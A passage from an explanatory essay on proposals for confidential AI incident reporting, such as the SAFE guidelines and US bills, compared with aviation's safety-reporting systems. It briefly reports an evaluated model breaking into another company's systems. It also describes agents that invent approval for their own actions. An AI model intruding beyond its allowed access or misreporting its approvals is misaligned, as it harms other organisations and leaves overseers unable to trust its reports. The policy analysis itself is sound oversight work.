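The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting for an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, opened the proposal for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance joined the foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports.

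Under the draft, an organisation would file a confidential report within four business days, and preliminary findings would become public after 30 days. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that the draft gives those who report no legal protection and names no independent holder of the data. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, organisations would have to preserve evidence including tool calls, permissions and human approvals. Anyone tracking autonomy would want these facts, but SAFE would collect them only after something had gone wrong.

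Accascina supports the comparison with ASRS but objects that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role, since governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina would also have the lessons published by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

Other proposals would give the US government a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has suggested a voluntary federal hub inspired partly by ASRS. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a confidential channel for developers and the public, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that it has no whistleblower protections. A separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make some reports mandatory.

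The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the AI developers' industry body, argues that voluntary information sharing generally suits near misses better than formal incident reporting does. Aviation's experience supports that view, but the Forum's members have an interest in keeping such events out of a compulsory system. None of these proposals would pool records of routine sessions, so none would create an AI version of ASIAS.

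### Does the comparison hold?

Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety because a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI developers share some of this interest because one company's agent can harm another company. In July 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. But developers also compete to sell agents that need less supervision, and a rival could use a damaging report in its marketing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that confidentiality, as in aviation, could make companies less reluctant to report. Confidentiality would help protect a company's reputation, though a detailed report might still reveal how its product works.

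Standardisation is a bigger obstacle. Airlines all measure altitude the same way, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI measure even running time differently. However, companies can agree on common data fields, and ASIAS already combines written reports with recorder and radar data. MITRE has also helped health insurers and government agencies pool fraud data through a trusted third party, so the model can work outside aviation, at least where every participant loses money to the same problem.

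Near misses are also harder to recognise with AI agents than in aviation. Investigators can measure the distance between two aircraft, even if they disagree about how close is too close. When a user refuses an agent's request to delete a file, the agent may have nearly caused a disaster, or the user may just have preferred another approach. A workable definition might include only actions that would have been hard to reverse and were stopped by the last available safeguard.

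Confidential reporting also depends on someone noticing the near miss. A pilot is in the cockpit, but an agent that runs overnight may have nobody watching it, so the most autonomous work could produce the fewest reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests also collecting reports from people and organisations that deal with an agent, and points out that existing programmes don't accept reports from agents themselves. Reports from agents could fill some gaps, but attackers might flood the system with false ones, and an agent that invents approval for its own actions can't be relied on to report them accurately.

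*Beyond Training* (2026) defends the comparison between AI and aviation mainly on the basis of aviation's institutions. It argues that airlines, regulators and accident investigators need to be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. This argument does not depend on agents resembling aircraft, and it applies well to AI developers that investigate their own products.

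A reader of Accascina's essay objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, while an AI oversight body might know only what developers choose to disclose. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. Outsiders sometimes see an agent's actions, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed it. But they may have no way to notice an agent that works entirely inside its owner's systems and harms nobody else.
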